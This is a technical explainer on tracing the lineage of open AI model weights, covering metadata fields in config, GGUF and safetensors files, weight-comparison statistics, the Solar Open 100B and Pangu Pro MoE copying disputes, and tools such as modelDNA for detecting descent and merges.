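The Llama3-V case of June 2024 involved a different kind of copying. Bin Adil and Aamir list it among the incidents that led them to build their tool, and describe Llama3-V as substantially copied from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Both projects' names refer to Meta's Llama 3, so Llama-style tensor names would be unsurprising in either. Matching names would not have been enough to show copying, because an honest project built on the same parts could have had them too.

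Models trained independently can have the same tensor names and shapes. OpenLLaMA's developers set out to reproduce Meta's first Llama model with openly available data, and they used the same design but trained their own weights. A tool that relied on names and shapes would wrongly report OpenLLaMA as a descendant of Llama. Bin Adil and Aamir deliberately include it in their reference database to test for this mistake.

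Matching names are good evidence of shared code or a shared convention. A match on an unusual name, such as Yi's `ln1` among Llama-style names, is stronger evidence of a link to a particular codebase. Matching shapes show that one model's weights would fit in the other, which must be true of an unmodified copy but is far from proof of one.

A mismatch doesn't rule out descent either, because developers can add or remove layers. SOLAR-10.7B, one of Bin Adil and Aamir's test cases, has 48 layers and came from a model with 32. Their tool found no match and reported the difference in layer count. The shapes still hint at a link to Mistral-7B, because 48 layers of its size, plus its embedding, final normalisation and output matrix, come to 10.73 billion weights, close to the 10.7 billion in SOLAR's name. Only comparing the stored numbers could show whether the layers are related.

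## What training and conversion tools write into the file

Tensor names and shapes can show that a model fits a known design, but many files also include the name of a parent model. Training, conversion and compression programs add such records when they save a file, often without the user noticing.

| Trace | Who writes it, and when | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| `_name_or_path` in `config.json` | Transformers, on saving | Where the program loaded the model from |
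| `transformers_version` in `config.json` | Transformers, on saving | The library version that last saved the settings |
| `base_model` in the model card | The uploader, or a training or merging tool | The stated parent |
| `general.source.*` and `general.base_model.*` in GGUF | llama.cpp's converter, from the model card or the user | The stated source and parents |
| `quantize.imatrix.*` in GGUF | llama.cpp's quantiser, on compressing | The calibration files |
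| `ss_*` in safetensors `__metadata__` | Training scripts for image adapters, on saving | Training data, settings and base model |
| `training_args.bin` | Transformers' training program, on saving | Training settings, folders and sometimes the computer's name |

### Settings that Transformers saves

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, reproduce the `config.json` of rockchatbot, a small chat model on Hugging Face. These lines bear most on its origin:

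```
"_name_or_path": "microsoft/DialoGPT-small"    the model the program loaded
"architectures": ["GPT2LMHeadModel"]           its class in Transformers
"model_type": "gpt2"                           the code family
"task_specific_params":
   {"conversational": {"max_length": 1000}}    a setting for chat
"transformers_version": "4.2.2"                the library that saved the file
```

The developer evidently loaded DialoGPT-small, a chat model from Microsoft, and saved the result under a new name. The chat setting probably came with the rest of DialoGPT-small's configuration, which has the same setting. These settings can't have been saved before January 2021, when version 4.2.2 of Transformers came out.

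Both tool-written fields describe the most recent load and save. If a developer trains a model, saves it to disk and later loads that copy for more work, `_name_or_path` can change from the parent's name to a local folder's path. Ajibode and colleagues found `/tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x` in one compressed model from the account PrunaAI. That path shows only that the program loaded the model from a temporary folder. The repository's name, however, still includes the parent's name.

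### Parents named in model cards

An uploader can type `base_model` into the model card, but a program often fills it in. Transformers' training program can generate a card that takes the parent's name from `_name_or_path` and adds the tag `generated_from_trainer`. In the parent–child pairs that Ajibode and colleagues studied, 38,165 child models had this tag but their parents didn't.

Merged models, which combine the weights of several parent models, are often better documented than other models. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that people make many of them with a few popular libraries, which typically list the parents in the model card.

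### What conversion adds to a GGUF file

llama.cpp's converter copies the parent named in the model card into the GGUF file. For the model's own name, it can also use `_name_or_path`, or the name of the folder that holds the model. A strange `general.name` may therefore be somebody's private folder name.

The available fields have changed over time, which helps date a file. The code change `convert-*.py` removed `general.source.huggingface.repository` and added `general.source.repo_url` and the numbered parent fields. A file with the removed field probably came from an older converter. A later change, in llama.cpp's *gguf-py*, gave each training dataset its own numbered entry with a name, author, version and web address. The format specification in Debian's *gguf.md* still lists a single `general.datasets` field, so a program that reads only that field will miss the newer entries.

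Compression can leave another trace. Before rounding the weights, a developer can run the model on a sample text to measure which weights matter most. *gguf formats*, a guide to the process, describes storing the measurements in an importance matrix and passing it to the quantiser. llama.cpp then records the matrix file in `quantize.imatrix.file` and the sample text in `quantize.imatrix.dataset`, along with two related counts. The specification doesn't list these keys. The values can be full paths, and the same unusual path in two files suggests that the same person compressed both models, but it doesn't show who trained them.

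### Training records in image adapters

People who make adapters for image generators such as Stable Diffusion often use scripts by the developer kohya, which write dozens of `ss_` entries to the safetensors header. These are the most revealing:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| `ss_dataset_dirs` | The name of each image folder, its number of images and how often training repeated them |
| `ss_tag_frequency` | Each caption tag, with a count |
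| `ss_sd_model_name` | The base model's file name or hub name |
| `ss_sd_model_hash`, `ss_new_sd_model_hash` | A short and a full hash of the base model's file |
| `ss_training_started_at`, `ss_training_finished_at` | The times of the training run |

A match on the full hash identifies the exact base file. The short hash is weaker because it covers only 65,536 bytes from one place in the file and keeps eight characters of the result.

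*lora inspector*, a program that displays these records, includes output for an adapter trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) of 2,025 batches. The adapter has rank 8 and alpha 4. These scripts divide alpha by rank to get the scaling factor, which is 0.5 here.

Some entries depend more on the script than on the model, so the full hash is better evidence of which base model was used. According to the changelog in *kohya ss*, a version of these scripts, the August 2023 release changed the base version it writes for adapters of Stable Diffusion XL from 0.9 to 1.0. Version 1.0 had come out in late July, so an adapter trained on it with the older script could be wrongly labeled 0.9.

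### Saved training arguments

Transformers' training program also saves a file named `training_args.bin`, a pickle of the object that holds the run's settings. These include the learning rate, batch size, random seed and output folder. They also include the log folder, whose default name in many versions combines the start time with the computer's network name.

The model doesn't need this file to run. To see what is in it, a reader should extract the pickle from the zip archive and list its instructions with `pickletools` instead of loading the file.

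### How many models name a parent

Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of Hugging Face models specify a parent. Bin Adil and Aamir cite the same work for the claim that over 60% have no documented parent, but Horwitz and colleagues use "over 60%" for models without a model card and for the unknown share of their map of models. Elsewhere, they put the share without a card at over 50%. The figure below 30% is the most direct measure of how many models have a named parent. Some of the rest have no parent to name because they were trained from scratch.

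A named parent model may also no longer be on the hub. Of 33,870 source models that Horwitz and colleagues identified, 1,612 were missing. One deleted repository, `runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5`, left 3,038 broken references.

Bin Adil and Aamir describe a Hugging Face campaign that asked volunteers to propose missing metadata by hand. Horwitz and colleagues inspected the 800 largest groups of related models themselves.

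Ajibode and colleagues automatically collected the names of parent models from a January 2025 snapshot of the hub. The snapshot has 1,048,575 entries, exactly the number of rows that fit below a header in an Excel sheet, so the list may have been cut off. They kept 317,133 language models with a task label and a readable `config.json`. For each model, they took the parent's name from `_name_or_path`, or from the card's `base_model` if that name was missing or incomplete.

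This produced a name for 93.46% of the models, or about 296,000. Many of the names were local folders or didn't match any model in the collection, which left only 150,951 parent–child pairs. A merged model can appear in several pairs, so at most 48% of the models had a usable parent.

### Predicting the missing fields

Ajibode and colleagues then built SemFin, a program that predicts a model's missing metadata: its licence, task, architecture family, the library it uses and the method that produced it, such as fine-tuning or compression. SemFin doesn't predict the parent model.

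SemFin looks at which settings appear in `config.json`, ignoring their values, and which tags the repository has. A separate classifier for each field learned from models where that field was known, within a training set of 298,527. The test used 16,579 other models for which all five fields were known. As a comparison, the team also took a majority vote among related models:

| Field | SemFin's accuracy | Best vote among relatives, when it gave an answer |
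|---|---|---|
| Architecture family | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| Library | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| Task | 91.3% | 82.1% |
| Production method | 83.2% | 68.0% |
| Licence | 74.2% | 67.6% |

SemFin's main advantage is that it always gives an answer, while the two voting methods gave no answer for 7.5% and 16.6% of the models. But its best result has little practical value, because every `config.json` in the study already stated the architecture family. The result for production methods is hard to interpret because the team created the correct answers by searching for keywords in settings, tags and model names. SemFin may partly have learned to reproduce that search, although the team removed words that exactly matched an answer.

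SemFin's predictions are least accurate for licences, where about one in four is wrong. Horwitz and colleagues reported 85% accuracy from a vote among related models on different test data, so it isn't clear that SemFin is better. Even a correct prediction wouldn't settle the legal position, because only the rights holder can grant a licence. The predictions can help find repositories that need checking, but a user still has to ask the maker.

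### How far to trust a field

Matching records may all come from a single entry. If the training program takes the card's `base_model` from `_name_or_path` in `config.json`, and the GGUF converter copies it from the card, all three files will list the same parent, even if the original entry is wrong. Ajibode and colleagues found no disagreements in models that listed a parent in both `config.json` and the card. But one program often writes both, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent records.

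Settings also pass from model to model. In the same study, child models kept 98.2% of their parent's setting names on average. An inherited value, such as the mistaken attention window in copies of Mistral 0.2, is a clue to the origin of the settings, not of the weights.

Anyone can change these records. In llama.cpp's source code, values the user supplies replace those the converter found. An example in *Metadata Override*, a page of the project's documentation, lists Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, as training data and gives it an identifier that looks made up. The converter cannot check whether the model trained on that data. MBASE's *About GGUF Files* shows that the quantiser also has an override option.

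An upload date is harder to falsify because the hub sets it. Horwitz and colleagues found that the parent model was uploaded before the child in 99.73% of more than 400,000 documented relationships. A stated parent with a later date than its child deserves a closer look, though its maker may have uploaded it again. Hugging Face only began storing creation dates in March 2022, so its dates don't show the order in which older models were uploaded.

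A missing field is weak evidence that someone hid information. In *No metadata found*, Shaiktit asked about an image adapter with no training records. The maker replied that an older version of kohya's script had no option to store them, and that the adapter worked without them. The GGUF specification advises programs to treat an omitted value as unknown. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports a conflict only when a repository names a parent model and the weights strongly contradict it.

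A name left in the file by accident can be much better evidence of a model's origin than a stated parent. If a company describes a model as its own work but `_name_or_path` contains a folder named after a competitor's model, the most likely explanation is that somebody loaded the competitor's model, or at least its settings, during development. The company had no reason to put that name there deliberately. The evidence is strongest if the name was in the first upload, which a reader can check in the repository's version history, and weak if the file came through someone with a motive to add the name.

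### What makers publish by accident

The same leftovers can reveal details about the maker. Ajibode and colleagues quote file paths that appear to contain personal user names, including one in a staff folder on a shared storage system. In image adapters, folder names and tag counts can reveal whose pictures or which artist's work the maker used, even if the images stay private.

`training_args.bin` can contain an access token for the maker's Hugging Face account if the maker passed the token as a training setting. Transformers hides the token when it prints the settings as text, but pickling the whole settings object can preserve it. Anyone who finds the token while it is still valid could change the maker's repositories if the token's permissions allow it.

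TensorBoard, a program for plotting training runs, also puts the computer's network name in the names of its log files. In 24,569 of the pairs that Ajibode and colleagues studied, the child had a `tensorboard` tag that its parent lacked. This roughly indicates how often people publish such logs, but not how often the computer's name identifies a person. The study doesn't count personal paths or tokens. The drop from 296,000 parent names to 150,951 pairs doesn't show how many there were, because the rejected names include harmless temporary folders and models outside the collection.

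### Inspecting and removing the records

A maker can check `config.json` and the model card in a text editor, and can read the header of a safetensors or GGUF file without loading the weights. *gguf format* lists a browser-based editor for GGUF metadata. Debian documents a command-line tool that copies a GGUF file while changing or deleting chosen fields.

Removing metadata from a safetensors file means rewriting its header. The `format` entry is best kept, because some versions of Transformers fail to load a file without it. kohya's scripts have an option to leave out most training records, though the file still records the rank, the alpha and the base version. The simplest way to deal with `training_args.bin` is not to upload it.

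Cleaning the current version of a repository isn't enough if the old version is still in its history. A maker who has published a token should revoke it before removing the file, since someone may already have copied the token. After changing a weight file, the maker has to publish a new hash and sign the file again.

Removing all the metadata makes the model harder to use and to trace. Without the tag counts, users of an image adapter may not know which words trigger its style. Without the parent model's name, they can't easily check which licence applies or whether a fault in the parent affects their copy. A maker can avoid most of these problems by replacing a private path with the parent's public name and version, and by moving the useful training settings to the model card.

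## Testing descent by comparing stored weights

A model file still contains the weights after its maker deletes every descriptive field. If the model descends from another one, its weights started as copies of that model's weights, and most further training changes each one only slightly. Anyone who has both files can therefore test for descent by comparing the weights, without relying on the tensor names or the parent field.

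### Exact copies

Two weight files with the same hash hold the same weights, so one is a copy of the other or both are copies of a third. To save storage space, Hugging Face compares file hashes to find re-uploaded files and stores only one copy of each, according to *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025).

A file's hash covers the header and all the tensors, so it misses partial copies. Hashing each tensor's bytes separately finds them. For example, version 0.3 of Mistral-7B has a larger vocabulary than version 0.2, so its embedding and output matrices have different shapes and the hash of the whole file changes. But *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), a study of how model updates affect safety filters, reports that the other 289 tensors are identical bit for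 bit. Mistral AI evidently kept all 32 layers and changed only the parts that depend on the vocabulary.

Hashes can also expose wrong labels. EleutherAI published checkpoints from throughout the training of its Pythia models so that researchers could study how a model develops. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) describes a check that hashes the weights of every checkpoint and flags any two training steps that match. It flagged Pythia-2.8B. A widely mirrored copy of the standard model held the weights of the "deduped" version, a separate model trained on data without duplicates. A community report also found identical files across early training steps, up to step 6,300. A researcher who trusted the labels would have concluded that training changed nothing during those steps.

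A match on a large trained tensor is about the strongest evidence of copying there is, because two separate training runs would practically never produce the same millions of numbers. But it doesn't show who copied whom, and it means little if the tensor was never learned. *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Storage Compressibility* (2024) found that duplicate layers took up only 5.72% of layer storage in a collection of roughly 576 GB of models. Layers stored as whole numbers were largely duplicates, probably because they hold counters, position numbers and masks that many models share.

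The rate is low partly because a single training step usually changes at least one number in every tensor it updates, which changes the tensor's hash. Tensors that training doesn't update still match exactly. For example, if a developer trains a LoRA adapter for only the attention matrices and adds it to the parent's weights, the feed-forward tensors keep their old hashes.

Changing the number type also breaks a match, but a reader can sometimes restore it. Widening a BF16 number to 32 bits only adds zeros, so converting it back recovers the original bytes. Rounding from 32 bits to 16 permanently loses digits, but a reader who has the 32-bit original can round it the same way and hash the result. To match a quantised copy, the reader would have to repeat the compression with the same program and settings.

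### Small differences

When the hashes differ, the next step is to subtract one model's weights from the other's, position by position. Wang and colleagues did this for three fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The differences from the base model were tiny and formed a narrow bell shape around zero. The differences were much larger and less structured when they compared Llama-3.1-8B with three models of the Mistral-7B-v0.3 family, whose design is almost the same apart from the embedding and output matrix. Subtracting weights can therefore distinguish models that can't be told apart by comparing names and shapes.

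Wang and colleagues also count how many bits differ. For two models with $n$ weights each, their bit distance is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(w_i, \hat w_i)$$

where $H$ is the number of differing bits between two stored numbers. They used it to sort 311 language models into families. It is only a rough measure of how far a weight has moved. In BF16, 1.0 and the next number above it differ in one bit, but 1.0 and the next number below it differ in eight.

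These measurements come from research on saving disk space. A storage system can keep one model in full and store only the differences for its relatives, but it must first identify them. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorDex*, found usable family metadata for only 25.8% of 2.75 million Hugging Face repositories in March 2026, so they match tensors by content instead.

Their results also show that the closest match isn't always the parent. For five versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, storing each as differences from the original base model saved 29% of the space, while storing differences from the best partner for each version saved 47%. The best partners for four tensors of one model came from four different models. A close match therefore places a model in a family, but the matching model may be another descendant of the same base rather than the parent.

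### Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation

Most tests of descent reduce the comparison to one number between −1 and 1. Cosine similarity treats two lists of weights, $a$ and $b$, as arrows and measures whether they point the same way:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Pearson correlation first subtracts each list's own average, $\bar a$ or $\bar b$:

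$$r(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

Subtracting the mean matters a great deal when all the numbers are positive. For example, the list (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) rises while (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) falls, and their correlation is −1. Their cosine is 2.98/3.02, or about 0.987, because both lists consist of numbers near 1.

The effect follows from a formula. If the lists have means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ and standard deviations (typical distances from the mean) $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$, then

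$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\mu_a\mu_b + r\,\sigma_a\sigma_b}{\sqrt{(\mu_a^2+\sigma_a^2)(\mu_b^2+\sigma_b^2)}}$$

With no correlation at all ($r = 0$) and standard deviations of 23% of the mean, the cosine is still 0.95.

The large matrices in a language model don't have this problem because their weights average close to zero. Cosine and correlation therefore nearly agree for these matrices, and both are close to zero for unrelated models. But normalisation weights usually start training at 1 and stay mostly positive, so two sets of them are likely to have a high cosine even if the models are unrelated.

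### The Solar Open 100B dispute

A high cosine similarity between normalisation weights set off a public dispute in South Korea in January 2026. The AI company Upstage had entered Solar Open 100B, a language model with 100 billion weights, in a government programme for models that Korean teams train from scratch. Digital Today reported that Ko Suk-hyun, the head of Sionic AI, argued on GitHub on 1 January that the model was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. KoreaTechDesk reported that he had found a similarity of 96.8%. Sionic AI later said the claim rested on a cosine similarity of 0.99.

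Sionic AI then tested its own argument again. In Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, the cosine between the two models' normalisation weights reaches 0.99 in the most similar layer and averages 0.95, but the correlation averages about 0.01. The company ran the same comparison on a known descendant of GLM-4.5-Air, INTELLECT-3, and on Phi-3.5-MoE, a model that Microsoft developed independently:

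| Pair | Relation | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | Fine-tuned from it | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open 100B | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By the original measure, Phi would have looked at least as likely as Solar to be derived from GLM. Sionic AI also compared every Solar layer with every GLM layer. If Solar had started from GLM's weights, layers with the same number should have been clearly more similar than layers with different numbers, but their average cosine similarities were 0.950 and 0.940, respectively.

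Sionic AI checked whether INTELLECT-3 scored 1.00 because its developers had frozen the normalisation weights. It found that training had changed more than 90% of the values in the first three layers, but under 10% in most of the later ones. The changes were so small that the correlation stayed near 1. An ordinary fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air should therefore have scored near 1 too, so Solar's score makes that origin very unlikely. Sionic AI concludes only that normalisation weights can't settle either way whether Solar came from GLM-4.5-Air.

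Upstage had already replied on 2 January, at a briefing for about 70 people from industry and government. Its chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, showed training logs and checkpoints. According to KoreaTechDesk, these records included curves of the training error, which began high and fell gradually, as it does when a model starts from random weights. Such records are more direct evidence than any similarity score, provided outsiders can examine them. A series of checkpoints leading from random numbers to the published weights would be very hard to fake. KoreaTechDesk also reported that the science ministry would carry out another round of verification. The ministry judges originality by whether a model started from random weights and has complete training records.

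Two of Upstage's other arguments are weaker. According to Digital Today, Kim said that the disputed weights made up only 0.0004% of the model and that the other 99.9996% was completely different. KoreaTechDesk instead reported that 0.0004% of the parameters matched. Digital Today's version fits the arithmetic, since two normalisation tensors of 4,096 numbers in each of 48 layers come to 393,216 weights, or about 0.0004% of 100 billion. The figure is therefore the size of the part that Sionic AI examined, not evidence about the rest. A true match on even that small part would have been strong evidence against Upstage.

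Kim also compared the tokenizers. Solar's has 196,000 entries and GLM's about 150,000, and they share about 80,000. That is 41% of Solar's vocabulary, whereas Kim said that tokenizers from one family usually share more than 70%. But it is 53% of GLM's vocabulary, so the result depends partly on which vocabulary is the denominator. More importantly, a company can replace a tokenizer and keep the layers, as Mistral AI did with version 0.3.

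### The Pangu Pro MoE dispute

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI used a different measure to claim that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the group calculated the standard deviation of the attention matrices in each layer, which gives a curve across the model's depth, and then measured the correlation between the two models' curves. The correlation was 0.927, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs and above 0.9 for known descendants.

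Huawei denied that its model derived from Qwen. The repository with the analysis disappeared, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party was able to repeat the calculations.

Later measurements weaken the accusation. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) applied the same kind of test to 27 pairs of models from different developers with no shared base, and the scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.96. Fifteen pairs scored above 0.7, the top of HonestAGI's background range, and five scored above 0.927. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, for instance, scored 0.952. All 20 pairs in which one model had started from the other scored at least 0.997.

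Chen and colleagues may have implemented the test slightly differently, so the scores may not be exactly comparable. Still, 0.927 now looks unremarkable for two unrelated models. Each curve has only a few dozen points, and if the spread of the weights tends to rise or fall with depth in many models, their curves will correlate without any shared weights. The score doesn't rule out descent in Huawei's case either, because heavy retraining or a change of architecture could lower a true descendant's score below 0.997.

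Both disputes began with a score that looked high only because the accuser had compared it with too few unrelated models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* describes a test that avoids picking a threshold by eye. To compare two models, a program generates many rearranged copies of one model's weights, all of which would have been equally likely if the models had been trained independently. It calculates how often a copy matches the other model as well as the original does. This gives a p-value, the probability of so close a match arising by chance. The test covered 21 models with Llama 2's architecture, 12 of them fine-tunes of Llama 2 and nine trained independently. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. The method relies on assumptions that usually hold in practice, but it doesn't cover models whose architecture has changed.

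### How modelDNA samples a model

Comparing every weight of two 7-billion-weight models means downloading about 29 gigabytes. modelDNA, the tool that Bin Adil and Aamir released in July 2026, reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model and compares them with stored samples from 37 base models. It takes about two minutes per model and needs no graphics processor.

The samples must come from the same positions in every model, or the comparison would be meaningless. modelDNA first translates tensor names into common roles, such as "attention query". It then hashes the role, the layer number and a fixed seed to choose which parts of the matrix to read. This choice doesn't depend on the original tensor name or the weights, so two models with matching shapes are always sampled in the same places. The tool reads 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers from each matrix. For a model like Mistral-7B, with seven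 matrices in each of 32 layers, that comes to 235 megabytes at two bytes per number.

The tool then compares four kinds of evidence:

| Signal | What modelDNA compares |
|---|---|
| Spread | The standard deviation of each kind of matrix, layer by layer (HonestAGI's method, extended to the feed-forward matrices) |
| Short tensors | Normalisation weights and biases |
| Sampled weights | The cosine similarity of the sampled numbers |
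| Spectra | The 32 largest singular values of some matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions |

Comparing sampled weights usually gives the clearest result. Bin Adil and Aamir tested a compressed GGUF copy of Mistral-7B-v0.1. The tool read 149 megabytes of the file, decompressed the sampled weights and undid the converter's reordering of rows. The copy's weights had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with those of its parent and 0.003 with those of an unrelated model of the same shape.

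A statistical model turns the four signals into a probability. If a signal is unavailable, for example because the shapes differ, the tool substitutes the average value for unrelated models, so missing evidence never raises the score. Above 0.90, the tool reports a match and classifies it as an exact copy, a quantised copy, a fine-tune or a more heavily retrained descendant. Strong matches with two different families suggest a merge. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports only an unresolved family resemblance. The remaining verdicts are "no match" and "insufficient evidence". Bin Adil and Aamir set the thresholds this way because they consider it worse to report a false match than to miss a real one.

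### What the tests of modelDNA found

Bin Adil and Aamir collected 15 models whose makers had documented the parent outside the unverified `base_model` field. They set aside two that they expected their tool, modelDNA, to struggle with: SOLAR-10.7B and a copy in a compression format it can't unpack. For each of the other 13, modelDNA ranked the right parent first among eight candidates. The lowest probability it gave to a true parent was 0.943. The highest score among 107 pairs from different families was 0.660, below the 0.90 threshold.

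Some of the finer classifications were wrong. The tool labelled Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a fine-tune of Llama 2, as a quantised copy. Fine-tuning had changed the weights so little that the cosine similarity between the two models was 0.9998, and their files use different 16-bit number types, so the tool classified the difference as a simple conversion. It also failed to detect that AlphaMonarch-7B comes from a chain of merges, because all of its ancestors belong to the Mistral family.

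The sample is too small to support claims about the whole hub. If the tool wrongly matched 2.8% of unrelated pairs, a test with 107 independent pairs would still produce no false matches about one time in 20. The pairs here aren't fully independent, because the same models appear in many of them. Even at a much lower error rate, scanning millions of repositories against 37 base models could produce thousands of false matches.

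The probabilities are also less reliable than the rankings. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the statistical model to artificial examples, because 13 real descendants are too few to show whether a probability of 0.94 means being right 94% of the time. They advise users to rely on the verdicts and rankings. The test also did not settle how much weight the spread signal deserves, because the results of Chen and colleagues call into question the background range behind it. The other three signals reduce the damage if the spread signal misleads.

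### Recovering the recipe of a merged model

Many developers make new models by averaging existing ones. If two parents $A$ and $B$ are averaged in the proportions 60 to 40, every weight of the merged model is 0.6 times the matching weight in $A$ plus 0.4 times the matching weight in $B$. This also holds for any sample of weights taken from the same positions in all three models, so modelDNA can look for the proportions without reading the rest.

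It uses least squares, a standard method that picks the proportions with the smallest total squared error. Applied to the raw weights, the method gives unusable results. The parents of a merge are usually fine-tunes of one base model, and their weights have cosines above 0.99 with each other, so very different proportions fit almost equally well. Bin Adil and Aamir solve this by requiring the proportions to add up to one, which allows them to subtract the base model $x_0$ from everything:

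$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_i \beta_i\,(x_i - x_0)$$

Here $y$ is the merged model's sample, $x_i$ is a parent's sample and $\beta_i$ is that parent's share. Only the change made by each parent's own training remains, and separate training runs tend to change the weights in nearly unrelated directions.

A toy example shows why this works. Suppose the base has the weights (1.00, 2.00), parent $A$ has (1.02, 2.00), parent $B$ has (1.00, 2.03) and the merged model has (1.012, 2.012). All four lists look almost the same. Subtracting the base leaves (0.02, 0) for $A$, (0, 0.03) for $B$ and (0.012, 0.012) for the merged model, so $A$'s share is 0.012/0.02 = 0.6 and $B$'s is 0.012/0.03 = 0.4.

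Bin Adil and Aamir checked the method against merges whose makers had published the recipe. For Monarch-7B, the published shares are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. For NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, whose maker varied the proportions from layer to layer, the recovered values for the attention matrices had a correlation of 0.999 with the published ones.

The tool still did not classify Monarch-7B as a merge, because the mixture explained only 22% of what the best single parent left unexplained, and the tool requires at least 30%. The figure for NeuralPipe was 78%. The threshold is 30% because adding an irrelevant second parent to an ordinary fine-tune already explains about 25%. The merging method used for Monarch randomly deletes part of each parent's changes, which leaves noise that no mixture can explain.

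The user has to supply the list of possible parents, and an incomplete list gives misleading shares. When Bin Adil and Aamir listed AlphaMonarch-7B's grandparents but not its true parent, the tool assigned one grandparent a share of 0.44. When the list included the true parent, Monarch-7B, the tool assigned that model a share of 1.000.

### Which model came first

Cosine, correlation and bit distance give the same score whichever model comes first, so they can show that two models are related but not which is the parent. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat in which someone takes credit for another developer's model by presenting a close relative as its parent. A high similarity score would seem to support the false claim.

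*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies which of two models is the parent by using a third model from the same family, called a witness. Suppose two developers fine-tune the same parent, one moving the weights north and the other east. Seen from the parent, the two children are 90 degrees apart. Seen from the northern child, the parent and the other child both lie roughly to the south, so the angle between them is much smaller. If the eastern child is the witness, the method measures the angle from each of the other two models and picks the one with the wider angle as the parent.

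In terms of cosines, let $\rho$ be the cosine between the two children's changes, seen from the parent. Let $\lambda$ be the size of the first child's change divided by the size of the witness's. Seen from the first child, the cosine between the directions to the parent and to the witness is

$$\frac{\lambda-\rho}{\sqrt{\lambda^2+1-2\lambda\rho}}$$

If the changes are equal in size and unrelated ($\lambda = 1$, $\rho = 0$), the cosine is 0 measured from the parent and 0.71 measured from the child. The rule works as long as $\rho$ is less than $\lambda/2$. It can fail if the child has changed much less than the witness, or if the child and the witness learned similar things.

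Li and colleagues tested the method on 176 language models from 16 families. With a single witness, it got the direction of descent right in 95.3% of cases. Two older rules, which identify the parent by its smaller weights or by its different distribution of extreme weights, were right in 76.9% and 74.4% of cases. A variant of the witness method also identified the original base model in all 16 families, while each older rule did so in three.

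These results assume that somebody has already sorted the models into families and that at least one more relative is available. Telling a parent and child from two siblings is harder, and the method's accuracy on that task was 82.4%, averaged over both types of pair. The answers were checked against the parents that uploaders had declared on Hugging Face, some of which may be wrong. Most of the pairs link a base model directly to a descendant. To test longer lines of descent, Li and colleagues trained five chains of three successive models, and the method put all five in the right order.

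### Newer spectral methods

Chen and colleagues published one of the newest methods based on singular values. Their first measure, Trace, describes each matrix $W$ by a single number:

$$t(W) = \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix. For each type of matrix, this gives a curve across the layers. If the models have different numbers of layers, the method stretches the shorter curve to fit. It then calculates the correlation between the two models' curves and averages the result over seven types of matrix.

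Pairs of unrelated models scored 0.31 on average. Models of different sizes from one series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.65, and models with a shared base scored at least 0.997. Scores in the first two groups overlap. A random pair from the same series would score higher than a random unrelated pair 85% of the time, compared with 65.5% for HonestAGI's measure. This is a rough estimate because there were only ten same-series pairs.

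Trace is similar to HonestAGI's measure. The sum of a matrix's squared singular values equals the sum of its squared weights, so if the weights average about zero, $t(W)$ is their standard deviation multiplied by a constant that depends on the size of the matrix. Multiplying by a constant doesn't change a correlation, so the two measures should nearly agree for any one type of matrix. Trace's scores for unrelated models are probably lower because it includes the feed-forward matrices and because of the way it combines the results.

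When Chen and colleagues added a little random noise to the weights, Trace's scores stayed stable for models with a shared base, but not for all of the others. The score for Google's Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B fell from 0.617 to 0.029, and the score for Mistral-7B and Mixtral 8x7B fell from 0.868 to 0.426. The paper nonetheless describes Trace as stable under this noise.

Chen and colleagues' data also help address whether Mistral AI built Mixtral from Mistral-7B, which couldn't be determined from the matching shapes. They included an older measure, AWM, that pairs up the layers of two models and compares their attention matrices. No unrelated pair scored above 0.01 on it, and apart from Mixtral, no pair from the same series scored above 0.09. Mistral-7B and Mixtral scored 0.67, with or without the noise. This strongly suggests that the two models' attention weights have a common origin, although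 it doesn't show how Mistral AI made the experts.

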